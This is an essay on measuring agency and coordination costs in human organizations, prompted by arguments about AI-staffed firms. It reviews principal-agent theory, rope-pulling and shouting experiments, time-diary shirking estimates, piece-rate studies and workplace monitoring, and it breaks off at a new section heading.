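# Measuring agency and coordination costs in human organizations

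## Agency costs, coordination costs and how a loss is measured

People who work together in a firm, a ministry or an army usually produce less than they could. Part of the shortfall arises because they want different things. An employee may want an easy afternoon and a department head a bigger budget, so the organization spends money on checks and rewards to keep them working toward its goals. Economists call these losses agency costs. Another part, coordination costs, arises because joint work is hard to arrange even among people who agree. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors watch over other people's money less carefully than their own, and economists have since tried to measure the losses from such conflicts. In practice, this means estimating how much more an organization would achieve if all its members wanted the same thing.

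Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask this question because a developer can copy a trained system many times and, as *AGIs as collectives* points out, has strong incentives to do so. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that a company staffed by AI systems all loyal to one person would avoid almost all the internal costs that come from differing values. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a Google run by copies of one mind, with no conflict between employees and the company, though he is only 25 percent sure of his overall picture. Dai calls the internal costs "coordination costs", but much of his list, including monitoring and auditing, consists of agency costs in the sense above. Copies that agree perfectly might still duplicate each other's work. The economist Robin Hanson, disputing a forecast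 of AI catastrophe in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, points out that economists' models of agency typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. None of these writers estimates the size of the loss in human organizations.

### An owner and her shop manager

Suppose a woman owns a shop and hires a man to run it. She is the principal, the party for whom the work is done, and he is the agent, the party who does it. Under the definition in *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the principal must also give the agent some authority to make decisions. Here, the manager sets the opening hours, orders the stock and hires the Saturday help. The owner sees the week's takings but not how he spent the week, so when takings are poor, she cannot tell whether rain kept customers away or he closed early. Because she cannot fully observe him, he has a chance to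 act in his own interest, which is called moral hazard. He might steal from her, but he might also buy stock from a friend who charges a little too much.

If a shop's owner pays her manager a fixed salary, she is the residual claimant, meaning that she keeps whatever remains after wages, rent and suppliers' bills. When he closes early, she loses money and his pay stays the same. If he instead paid her a fixed rent for the shop and kept the rest, he would be the residual claimant and would bear the loss from closing early.

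A monitor's incentive to watch closely also depends on whether the monitor has a claim on the residual. The Fraser Institute's *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), explaining an argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, describes student research groups whose leaders had little reason to look hard for shirking, because they could not dismiss a shirker and had to go on studying alongside anyone they accused. In what Alchian and Demsetz called the classical firm, the monitor keeps the profit and so gains from catching shirkers. An owner who hires a salaried supervisor instead adds another agent, and hired supervisors need supervision themselves, as Mookherjee notes in *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009).

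### The three parts of agency cost

Jensen and Meckling defined agency cost as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, for example through audits, budget limits and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee his own conduct, such as by putting up a deposit that he forfeits if stock goes missing. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve her best.

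To illustrate how the parts trade off, suppose the shop would earn $100,000 a year if the manager ran it exactly as the owner wishes, and $80,000 if nobody checked on him.

| Checks in place | Cost of checks | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Monthly stock count | $3,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Stock count and outside bookkeeper | $6,000 | $8,500 | $14,500 |
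| Both, plus a daily audit | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

The owner should stop at the stock count, because the bookkeeper would cost $3,000 and save her only $2,500. In general, she minimizes *m* + *b* + *R*(*m*, *b*), where *m* is monitoring, *b* is bonding and *R* is the residual loss, and she adds checks until the last dollar spent reduces *R* by just one dollar. The minimum is above zero as long as checking costs something. But if the manager came to want exactly what she wants, she could drop the stock count too and save the whole $14,000.

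Jensen and Meckling analyzed a founder who manages his firm and sells some of its shares. While he owns all of them, a dollar of the firm's money spent on thicker carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent, it costs him 95 cents, so he buys carpet until the last dollar's worth gives him only 95 cents of enjoyment. This spending lowers the firm's value from *V\** to *V′*. Buyers who expect it will pay only (1 − α)*V′* for their shares, where α is the fraction he keeps, so his total wealth after the sale is (1 − α)*V′* + α*V′* = *V′*. He therefore bears the whole loss and has good reason to accept an audit that costs less than it saves.

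In "Theory of the Firm" (1976), Jensen and Meckling concluded that agency costs do not prove inefficiency. They wrote that calling these costs wasteful is like comparing a world where iron ore is scarce with one where it is free and finding fault with the first. The argument is sound for the founder in their model, who sells shares to outside investors, but it assumes that the buyers forecast his behavior without bias and that the sale price makes him bear its cost. A tax office has no founder and no share price, so the proof does not show that its losses are near the attainable minimum.

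Part of the fall from *V\** to *V′* is a transfer from the shareholders to the founder, because he enjoys his carpets. If he owns 95 percent of the shares, he buys carpet until the last dollar spent is worth 95 cents to him, and 5 cents of that dollar are lost. If he owns 10 percent, he keeps buying until the last dollar is worth 10 cents to him, and 90 cents are lost. Jensen and Meckling suspected that a bigger problem than perquisites was that a manager with a small stake loses interest in the effort of finding profitable new ventures. That loss is much harder to measure than spending on carpets, because there is no invoice for a venture that nobody looked for.

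### Coordination cost, and some cases that are hard to sort

A coordination cost is what people lose or spend in fitting together the work of several people, even when all want the same result. If the owner and the manager agree about everything but each orders umbrellas without telling the other, the shop may end up with twice as many as it can sell. That loss is a coordination cost, and so is the phone call that would have prevented it, though it is a smaller one. In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) distinguish between people who fail to act together because they do not want to and people who fail because they do not know how to.

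Coordination costs can limit specialization across a whole profession. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, ask why most pediatricians do not specialize in one childhood disease. A specialist would know more about that disease, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to go from one specialist to another. In Becker and Murphy's model, output per member of a team of *n* specialists is *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*), where *B* is the gain from specializing and *C* is the cost of combining the specialists' work. A team should grow until one more member adds as much to *C* as to *B*. Because they include shirking and other conflicts of interest in *C*, along with breakdowns in communication, their "coordination costs" are much broader than the term as defined here.

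A small model in Garicano and Rayo's survey separates the two losses. Two colleagues can each do a task of their own, worth anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, or they can do a joint task worth 1 in total. Each knows only the value of their own task. With full information, they would do the joint task whenever their own tasks added up to less than 1, and expected output would be 1.167. With no communication, it is 1. If each can send one word, "high" or "low", and they do the joint task when both send "low", the best cutoff between the words is two-thirds and expected output is 1.148. The remaining shortfall of 0.019 is coordination cost, since both follow the plan. If each instead keeps the full value of their own task but only half the value of the joint one, neither will do the joint task when their own is worth more than one-half. Expected output then falls to 1.125, and the further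 loss of 0.023 is agency cost.

Outside a model, we can classify a loss as an agency cost or a coordination cost by asking whether it would still have happened if everyone involved had wanted the same result. A loss caused by a misunderstood order usually would. In 1994 two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq. Garicano and Rayo trace the disaster to incompatible codes. The two services used the same acronyms for different places, and did not share the electronic codes that identify friendly aircraft. Misunderstanding is common in calmer conditions too. In Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, army battalion commanders said how they expected their company commanders to react to unexpected situation reports, then judged whether the actual reactions matched their intent. Only 17 of 32 did. Some of the company commanders may have understood the intent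 and disagreed with it, but they had no obvious private stake in doing so.

A withheld report is more often an agency cost. At JPMorgan, a trader and his direct boss obscured losses for months by recording trades at the most favorable prices of the day. At BP's refineries, many workers believed that some near misses went unreported, partly because people feared blame or retaliation. If the clerk who held a report did not know that anyone needed it, the loss would be a coordination cost. Garicano and Rayo also model a case in which boss and subordinate agree completely, yet the boss still does not hear the bad news. Courts or shareholders will punish a boss who went ahead after a warning, so the boss prefers not to ask. This loss is still an agency cost, because the conflict is between the boss and the people the boss answers to.

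Most of the time spent in a meeting to settle a turf dispute is an agency cost, even though it looks like coordination on a calendar, because it would not be needed if the department heads cared only about the common result. They would still need the half hour in which they find out who has the staff for the job, and that part is a coordination cost. The software company Siebel Systems had a long-running dispute of this kind, in which salesmen exaggerated the value of customizing a product and engineers exaggerated the cost. Siebel tied the pay and promotion of both groups to customer satisfaction, which reduced the conflict without giving anyone better information.

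Some remedies can reduce both agency costs and coordination costs. Garicano and Rayo cite Thomas Hubbard's research on electronic recorders in trucks. The recorders let companies check how fast and how carefully drivers drive, and also help them match trucks with loads. A company can't tell from the total saving alone how much came from better driver behavior and how much from better matching.

### Benchmarks, methods and the output multiplier

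Every estimate of a loss compares what happened with something that did not happen. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes Demsetz's 1969 warning against judging real institutions by an ideal norm instead of by other real institutions. One of the errors he listed was reasoning as if people could be different. Asking what an organization would achieve if all its members shared one goal makes that assumption. It would be unfair to criticize managers for falling short of that standard, since they cannot hire such people. The comparison is still a legitimate way to measure the loss from conflict, provided nobody mistakes the result for savings that a reform could deliver.

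Economists have used four methods to measure these losses, each with its own benchmark. The simplest is to count the people and hours that go into supervising, guarding or meeting, and compare the organization with one that needs none of this work. This measures monitoring but not the residual loss. It also includes some work that would be needed even if everyone agreed perfectly, such as the teaching that supervisors do.

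Researchers can compare contracts or incentives by observing similar work under, say, a fixed salary and a share of the takings. Both arrangements are real, as Demsetz wanted, but the difference in results measures only the part of the loss that the better contract removes. The comparison can also overstate that contract's benefit. Garicano and Rayo warn that strong rewards pull effort toward whatever the employer measures, so a shop manager on commission may sell more this month but neglect customers who would have come back.

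Researchers can instead compare the shop with the most productive one that has the same floor space and staff. The gap includes the effects of luck, talent and location as well as conflict and confusion, and the comparison misses the best shop's own agency costs. Finally, researchers can ask insiders about losses that do not appear in records, such as time spent on office politics, but the answers are guesses by people who may not be impartial. The four methods often measure overlapping parts of the same loss, so their results cannot be added together to get a total.

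Estimates of these losses can be converted to a common scale. Let *Y* be the output an organization would have without a given loss, and *s* the share of *Y* that it loses. The organization produces (1 − *s*)*Y*, so removing the loss multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). A loss of 5 percent gives a multiplier of 1.05, 20 percent gives 1.25, and 50 percent gives 2. The multiplier rises faster as the loss grows, so an estimated loss of 45 to 55 percent gives a multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2.

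The loss has to be expressed as a share of potential output. A loss equal to 25 percent of actual output is only 20 percent of potential output. The choice of what to count as output matters just as much. The shop's $14,000 loss is 14 percent of its potential profit, which gives a multiplier of 1.16. If its potential sales are $500,000, the same loss is under 3 percent of potential sales, which gives a multiplier of 1.03.

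Applying the share lost in a small organization to a large one also assumes that losses grow in proportion to activity. Hanson finds this plausible for agency losses. In Becker and Murphy's model, however, the coordination cost per member rises with team size. If so, a share measured in a shop would be too low for a ministry. Measuring losses by counting inputs also requires assumptions. If 20 of a firm's 100 employees do nothing but supervise, moving them to production multiplies output by 1.25 only if they are as good at the work as the other 80 and the firm has enough equipment and customers to keep them busy.

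## Experiments that separate lost effort from lost coordination

When a team in a firm falls short, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from reduced effort and how much from poor coordination. In a laboratory, researchers can remove one of these causes and measure the loss that remains.

### Ringelmann's rope and Steiner's identity

In the 1880s Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard workers could push or pull a load. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986), which describes his original report, notes that he was mainly interested in methods of pulling and compared groups with individuals only as a side question. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man pulled with an average force of 63 kg. Pairs reached 93 percent of the sum of their solo pulls, groups of three reached 85 percent (160 kg), and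 groups of eight reached 49 percent (248 kg). Psychologists call this fall in output per person the Ringelmann effect.

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed an identity for such shortfalls:

actual productivity = potential productivity − motivation loss − coordination loss

Potential productivity is easy to calculate for rope pulling, because nobody can specialize and the forces add up. Eight men who can each pull 63 kg have a potential of 504 kg. Motivation loss is the output lost because people try less hard than they would alone. It is an agency cost if they hold back to spare themselves. Coordination loss comes from pulling at different moments or in different directions, and it would occur even if everyone pulled as hard as they could.

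Ringelmann's output totals alone could not show whether his groups lost effort or coordination. Steiner put the loss down mainly to coordination, as Ringelmann himself had done. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a chance to pull out of step. Two men form one pair, three form three and eight form 28. Dividing the missing kilograms by the number of pairs gives between 8.8 and 9.7 kg for each group size, which fits Steiner's view. The figures would look the same if each extra co-worker made everyone slacken by about 7 percent of full effort, because the total loss would then also grow in proportion to *n*(*n* − 1).

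### Working alone in an imaginary group

In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) first repeated the rope pulling with 17 groups of six male students. They built a frame with footrests to prevent slipping and a crank to keep the rope taut, and each pull lasted at most six seconds. Pairs reached 91 percent of their potential, trios 82 percent and groups of six 78 percent. The decline was much less steep than Ringelmann's, and adding a fourth, fifth or sixth person made no significant difference.

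They then eliminated coordination loss by having each new student pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. Any drop below his solo performance therefore had to come from reduced effort. Each student joined five others who were secretly assisting the experimenters. Everyone wore a blindfold, supposedly for a study of visual feedback, and the student always took the front position. When he was meant to believe that others were pulling, the assistant behind him swayed the rope an inch or two, and he heard occasional sounds of exertion. None of the students became suspicious. The 36 whose results counted pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength with one imaginary partner, 85 percent with two and 86 percent with five.

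In the original version of this pseudo-group method, assistants who were not supposed to be pulling stood and watched, so a student pulling alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it. Latané and colleagues avoided this problem by switching from pulling to shouting. They blindfolded six men at a time and gave them headphones that played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or the others. A recorded voice announced who should shout. On some trials, one man heard a separate track saying that he would shout with one other man or with all five, while the rest heard that he would shout alone.

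The table shows output per person as a percentage of solo output. Lost effort is the shortfall in the pseudo-group, and lost coordination is the further shortfall in the real group.

| Task and group size | Real group | Pseudo-group | Lost effort (points) | Lost coordination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, 2 people | 91 | 90 | 10 | −1 |
| Rope, 3 people | 82 | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| Rope, 6 people | 78 | 86 | 14 | 8 |
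| Shouting, 2 people | 66 | 82 | 18 | 16 |
| Shouting, 6 people | 36 | 74 | 26 | 38 |

For six rope pullers, lost effort accounts for 14 of the 22 missing points (64 percent) and lost coordination for the other 8 (36 percent). For six shouters, lost effort accounts for 41 percent of the loss and lost coordination for 59 percent. The negative entry for rope pairs means only that the method could not detect coordination loss there. The real and imaginary rope groups consisted of different students, and the procedures differed slightly, so a gap of a few points is not very informative.

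Although the shouting experiment is good evidence about effort, it is poor evidence about coordination. The researchers measured sound pressure, but sounds from independent sources add up in power. Six people shouting at full strength would therefore register only about 41 percent of the sum of their solo pressures, and two people about 71 percent. Latané and colleagues had obtained almost the same figures, 40 and 71 percent, in an earlier experiment with clapping and cheering in plain view. They knew that sound waves interfere and listed this among the possible coordination losses. But no supervisor could recover this loss, and it is large enough to account for the whole coordination share in the table.

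Subtracting percentages is also misleading about how much a group would gain if its members tried harder, because bad timing would waste some of the extra effort too. If six rope pullers exert 86 percent of full effort and achieve 78 percent of potential output, about 91 percent of their effort registers on the gauge. Full effort would multiply their output by 1/0.86, or 1.16. Perfect coordination would multiply it by 1.10, and both together by 1.28. For six shouters, full effort alone would multiply output by 1/0.74, or 1.35.

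### Why people loaf, and when they stop

Latané and colleagues named the drop in effort social loafing. One of their explanations is close to the economists' account of moral hazard. When an experimenter can measure only the group's total, nobody can earn credit for working hard or blame for slacking. If the members split the credit equally, each of *n* people gets back only 1/*n* of what he adds, like a manager who owns a small part of the firm. In a group of six, the reward for extra effort falls by five-sixths, yet the students' effort fell by only about a quarter, so most of their effort evidently did not depend on their share of the credit. They may also have worked less because they expected others to slack, or because they decided that a certain amount of noise was enough.

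In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of loafing in a meta-analysis. People working in groups tried less hard by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. This unit makes it easy to compare tasks as different as shouting and solving puzzles, but converting it into a share of output requires knowing how much output varies between individuals. Loafing shrank or disappeared when others could judge each member's contribution, when the task mattered to the people doing it, and when they worked with friends instead of strangers. It also tended to disappear when people expected their partners to do badly and made up for them. Several of these conditions are common in ordinary jobs.

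### Teams on complex work

Shouting can't be divided into separate tasks, but most organizations exist because work can be, and a team that divides its work may achieve more than the sum of its members' solo efforts. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, tested this with crisis mapping, in which volunteers turn reports from a disaster area into a map that relief agencies can use. They recruited online workers, placed them in 47 teams of 1 to 32 people, and gave each team an hour to find reports of damage in 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines. Team members could chat and correct each other's entries, but had no instructions on how to organize themselves. Their pay depended on both their own active time and the team's result.

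In the largest teams, individual effort was about 30 percent lower than among people working alone. Members also shifted toward easier work, spending roughly half as much time classifying and locating damage and more time dismissing irrelevant tweets. Effort here means the number of actions a person took, weighted by how long each kind of action took on average, so someone who thought longer before each entry would count as making less effort. Still, the drop is notable because the workers knew the experimenters were monitoring their activity and paying them for it.

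Mao and colleagues then compared the teams with pools, which they made by combining the reports of randomly drawn people who had worked alone. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real events and avoiding false ones, teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, while pools of at least 16 averaged 0.348. The pools found more of the real events but also accumulated everyone's mistakes, whereas team members could reconcile conflicting reports. For small groups, pools generally did better than teams.

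Steiner's identity therefore needs another term for the gain from working together. On crisis mapping, this gain exceeded the losses once a team was large enough. The size of the advantage depends on the benchmark, though. Nobody cleaned up the pooled reports, and a single editor who removed their errors might have produced part of the same gain. Restoring the missing 30 percent of effort would not necessarily multiply the score by 1/0.7, or 1.43, because larger teams gained less from each additional hour of work.

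Whether groups outperform individuals also depends on the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms for the highest total score while following rules about who could live where. Adding students, rooms and rules made the puzzle harder without requiring special knowledge. Participants worked alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat. The researchers compared each group with three people working separately, so that groups had no advantage in numbers. According to the passage quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex puzzles, but not on simple ones. An employer would also consider wages, because three people who finish together in the time the fastest would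 have taken alone use three times as much labor.

A newer experiment with the same puzzle suggests the opposite. In *Better together*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) had 85 people solve easy or hard versions, alone or in groups of three over video. On easy puzzles, groups scored 100 percent of the maximum and individuals 94 percent. On hard ones, groups scored 90 percent and individuals 94 percent, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because each version had only seven groups and the statistical tests counted the three members of a group as separate cases although they gave a joint answer. Nederhand and colleagues also did not measure time, which was central to the efficiency comparison in 2021. They suggest that sharing one person's screen may have encouraged the other two to put in less effort.

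A task can also be complex because it demands specialist knowledge, and a partner may then help less. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) bases the claim in its title on an experiment in which people classified wildlife images alone or in pairs. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people do 20 different tasks alone or in groups of three or six. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the results ranged from groups that trailed the strongest individual by a factor of three to groups that beat that individual by 60 percent. Because results vary this much, a percentage measured on one task is a poor guide to another task, let alone to a whole firm.

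### From a six-second pull to a career

The rope and shouting experiments probably overstate how much people slacken in a lasting job. The students were mostly pulling or shouting with people they would not work with again, and little depended on the result. Because each student performed both alone and in groups, they could also save their strength for the trials in which the experimenter could see their individual scores, as Latané and colleagues point out. An employee has less chance to do this, and colleagues who work together for years learn who can be relied on. Employers can also promote and dismiss people. But if an employer prevents loafing by hiring supervisors, the supervisors' wages become part of the agency cost.

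There is also a bias in the other direction, because people may not give full effort in the solo performance used as the benchmark. When Latané and colleagues moved from clapping and cheering in plain view to shouting under headphones, average solo sound pressure rose from 4.73 to 9.22 dynes per square centimeter. The comparison is rough, because the groups were different and people raise their voices against loud noise, but it suggests that students who were supposedly shouting as loudly as they could had a good deal in reserve. The pseudo-group method measures how much effort falls when nobody can identify a person's contribution. It omits any effort the person already withheld when working alone, which is also part of the loss from differing goals.

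A rope puller can disagree with the experimenter only about how hard to pull, whereas a department head can work long hours on the wrong project or hide bad news, and neither would be measured as loafing. The move toward easier tasks in the crisis-mapping teams is a mild version of this problem. The experiments also test only a narrow kind of coordination. Ingham and colleagues expected established teams to lose less than strangers through bad timing, but their pullers had no information to pass on and no specialists to consult.

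The two experiments also had no groups of more than six, and their results imply different levels of effort in larger groups. Latané and colleagues fitted their pseudo-group results with a curve in which effort per person is proportional to *n* raised to the power −0.14, where *n* is group size. Extended to 100 people, the curve would put effort at about half the solo level. Ingham and colleagues' rope pullers showed no further decline after the third person, which would leave effort near 86 percent of the solo level in any larger group. The experiments cannot show which pattern, if either, holds in a department of 100.

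## Shirking, absence and what incentives and monitoring change

Economists who study effort in real jobs mostly look for shirking, which is the gap between the effort a worker gives and the effort he would give if the employer could see it or paid its full value. A worker who takes a short break so that the next hour goes better isn't shirking, because he would do the same if he owned the business. Workers may also produce too little without shirking, either because they lack skill or because a manager's bad instructions have them working hard on the wrong job.

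Differences in output between workers are poor evidence about effort. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) cites a study of unionized supermarket cashiers who receive no performance pay. Cashiers at the 90th percentile of speed produced 21 percent more than those at the 10th, but some of that gap must come from skill.

By the "full value" standard, some hourly workers may work too hard. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) models the strain of producing output *e* as *C*(*e*)/*A*, where *A* is the worker's ability and each extra unit adds more strain than the one before. If a unit is worth 1, the best level of output satisfies *C′*(*e*)/*A* = 1, because the strain of the last unit then equals its value. An employer who pays everyone the same hourly wage also sets everyone the same minimum output. The ablest workers stop at that minimum, well short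 of their best level, while the weakest have to go beyond theirs.

### Idle minutes and empty classrooms

In the American Time Use Survey, people report everything they did the previous day and where they did it. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, in *Unemployment and Effort at Work*, analyzed 35,548 of these diaries, which employees filled in between 2003 and 2012. The average employee was at the workplace for about 8 hours and 20 minutes. For 34 minutes of that time, or nearly 7 percent, the employee's main activity was something other than work. Eating took up about half of those minutes and leisure most of the rest. A third of employees reported no non-work time at the workplace.

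These minutes are only a rough guide to shirking, because a person who answers letters at half speed counts as working and someone with nothing to do counts as idle. Burda and colleagues found signs of both shirking and a lack of work when they compared states and months with different unemployment rates. The share of employees reporting any non-work was 6 percentage points lower at the highest unemployment rate in the data than at the lowest, as one would expect if people feared for their jobs. But those who did report some spent 2 percentage points more of their day on it, possibly because employers keep trained staff through a slump without having enough work for them.

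The self-employed are a useful comparison because they bear the cost of their own idleness. Of them, 41 percent reported any non-work, against 66 percent of employees. *Who Shirks at Work?* (Giménez-Nadal, Molina and Velilla, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Hamermesh that the self-employed spend half as much time on non-work as employees do. If that ratio held in the 2003–12 diaries, employees' extra non-work would be about 17 minutes a day, or 3.4 percent of their time at work. This estimate is crude because the self-employed may also differ from employees in temperament and trade.

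Giménez-Nadal and colleagues used diaries up to 2024 and excluded breaks that count as part of the job. They found that women shirked for an average of 25 minutes a day and men for 28. The share of workers who reported any shirking fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent over the two decades. Some of that fall may reflect more work from home, because the measure covers only what people do at the workplace and records no shirking for someone who works from home all day. Pay, occupation, household and local unemployment together did very little to predict who shirked.

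An earlier study that they describe found about 36 minutes of shirking a day in closely supervised occupations and 23 in unsupervised ones. Comparing occupations cannot show how supervision affects shirking, because employers have more reason to supervise jobs in which shirking is tempting.

Diaries of time at the workplace also miss people who never turn up. In public services in poor countries, absence can waste much more time than idleness at work. Attendance records there are unreliable, partly because the head teachers who keep them may be covering for themselves or their staff. Nazmul Chaudhury and colleagues (2006) instead sent observers on surprise visits to primary schools and clinics in six developing countries in 2002 and 2003. On average, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent. In India, a quarter of the teachers were absent, and only about half were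 teaching when the observers arrived.

Some of the missing staff were on authorized leave or official business, so these percentages are upper limits on absence through shirking. They can still understate the damage, because pupils miss lessons too. J-PAL, a research center at MIT that studies poverty, cites a survey in rural Bangladesh in which teacher absence was the most common reason adolescent girls had missed school in the previous week. Economic growth is a slow remedy, since a doubling of national income is associated with a fall of only 3.8 percentage points in absence among health workers.

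### Paying by the piece

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. The new scheme paid them about $20 for each piece of glass fitted and guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone whose piece earnings fell short. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. The company phased in the scheme gradually, so most of them worked under both systems and he could compare the same installer under hourly wages and piece rates.

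The published version of the study, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000), reports that output per worker at Safelite rose by 44 percent. Only about half of this gain came from people working harder or faster. The working paper puts the gain for the same installer at 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, or 22 percent. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, as the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others and the company found it easier to attract people like them.

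A simple before-and-after comparison of sick leave can be misleading. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 percent after the switch, but individual installers took about as much sick leave as before. Almost all of the drop came from turnover, as people who were often off sick left and healthier or more motivated ones replaced them.

A piece-rate worker might also be tempted to rush. At Safelite, bad work usually soon showed up as a broken windshield, and the installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass. Under another arrangement, a colleague had to redo the faulty job without pay, which gave the rest of the shop a reason to pressure careless installers.

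Lazear slightly overstates his case when he argues that the 22 percent can only be an effect of incentives. He controlled for the month and compared each installer with himself, but Safelite had new managers and did not choose at random which installers would switch first. If other improvements reached the same shops along with the piece rates, the estimate includes them.

Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided this problem with a small randomized experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. He divided each of three blocks of land into a piece-rate part and a fixed-wage part, and randomly assigned nine planters between them. Each planter worked equally often under both systems. The planters did not know about the experiment. Their managers told them the firm had not yet agreed on a price per tree for some of the land, which sometimes happened in the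 trade.

The men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages, over 60 planter-days under each system. After allowing for differences between the blocks, Shearer estimated the gain at 20 percent. The same person supervised both groups, and planting quality did not differ. The effect varied by block and by planter. It was 31 percent on one block and 8 percent on the block where planting was slowest. One planter planted only 15 more trees a day on piece rates, and another planted 407 more.

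If we treat output on piece rates as potential output, the installers had been losing 18 percent of it (1 − 1/1.22) and the planters 17 percent (1 − 1/1.20). The corresponding output multipliers are 1.22 and 1.20. A large company's records and a controlled experiment give reassuringly similar answers, although both jobs are physical, repetitive and done alone.

Piece-rate output is probably somewhat below what these workers would produce if they received the full value of their effort. In Lazear's model, a worker who gets a fraction *b* of each unit's value stops adding effort where *C′*(*e*)/*A* = *b*, which is below the best level whenever *b* is less than 1. Many Safelite installers also received the guaranteed pay, so fitting one more windshield might earn them nothing extra.

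The gain in output is also larger than the combined gain to the firm and its workers, because harder work is tiring and workers want compensation for it. The same installer's pay rose by about 10 percent after the switch. Shearer calculated that a permanent move to fixed wages would raise the tree-planting firm's cost per tree by only 2.7 percent, since planters who worked less hard would also accept lower pay. A firm that loses a sixth of its potential output to shirking may therefore have only a weak financial reason to prevent it.

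### Audits, cameras and colleagues

Performance pay gives employees a reason to exaggerate their output, so employers have to check it. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied this at an American telemarketing company that paid callers more for reporting more pledges. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the study involved 768 employees, who phoned potential donors on behalf of a nonprofit. The company called some donors back and challenged callers over pledges that the donors denied making. For the experiment, it varied how often it made these challenges at different sites, while still checking calls in the background so that the researchers knew the true rate of false claims.

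Where the company challenged fewer false pledges, a significant share of callers cheated more, as the standard theory of moral hazard predicts. Many others did not change their behavior. Callers who felt the company treated them badly were more inclined to take advantage, which helped to explain the difference. An employer who assumes that everyone is a potential cheat would therefore spend too much on monitoring, and might turn some honest employees into cheats by treating them as suspects.

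Pay that depends on beating colleagues can create further problems. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another experiment with callers who contacted donors, covering more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls. It reports that such pay raised productivity above its level under a fixed wage, but also led workers to cheat and sabotage one another.

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) worked with Seva Mandir, an Indian charity that ran village schools. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent. In a random half of the schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. The teacher's monthly pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. On surprise visits, the researchers found 21 percent of these teachers absent, compared with 42 percent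 in the other schools. Test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

The scheme increased the number of days taught by about 36% (79/58 = 1.36), but the study provides no way to convert the rise in test scores into a similar percentage. The money seems to have mattered more than the camera. Late in the month, some teachers had already missed so many days that another day's work would not increase their pay. They came in less often then than they did a few days later, when a new month began, although the camera was there both times.

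Hubbard's research on American trucks also covers more advanced systems, which report a truck's location as well as recording the trip. He estimated that by 1997 they had raised the use of truck capacity by 13 percent in trucks that had them, and by 3 percent across the industry. Much of the gain came from better matching of trucks with loads, so not all of the 13 percent reflects less shirking.

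A later American rule, in force from the end of 2017, required most long-distance truckers to record their driving hours electronically. Alex Scott and colleagues (2021) found that drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often, but accidents did not fall, and drivers at small companies committed more offenses such as speeding. They had fewer hours to cover the same distance, and the recording device did not stop them from driving faster. Office workers have found simpler ways around monitoring. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear busy.

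On average, electronic monitoring does not seem to raise performance much. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no improvement, and more stress among the people monitored. Monitoring has helped in some cases where employers could act on what they learned, which is much harder with keystroke counts. Erin Kelley and colleagues (2024) put tracking devices in Kenyan minibuses and gave a randomly chosen group of owners access to the data. Those owners changed their drivers' terms, the drivers took fewer risks with the vehicles, and profits rose.

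Colleagues can do some of the monitoring without extra pay. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) analyzed two years of scanner records from the cashiers whose differences in speed Hoffman and Stanton report. A cashier who slows down leaves more customers for the others, so her colleagues have a reason to care how fast she works. When the usual speed of the cashiers around her was 10 percent higher, her own speed rose by about 1.5 percent. The effect came from fast colleagues who could see her. Fast colleagues whom she could see but who had their backs to her had no effect, which suggests that the cause was social pressure rather than imitation.

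Peer pressure of this kind recovers only a modest amount of effort. If all of a cashier's colleagues moved from the 10th percentile of speed to the 90th, becoming 21 percent faster, her own output would increase by about 3 percent. The effect also depends on people being able to see and judge each other's work, which is much easier at a checkout than in a legal department.

### Jobs in which output is hard to count

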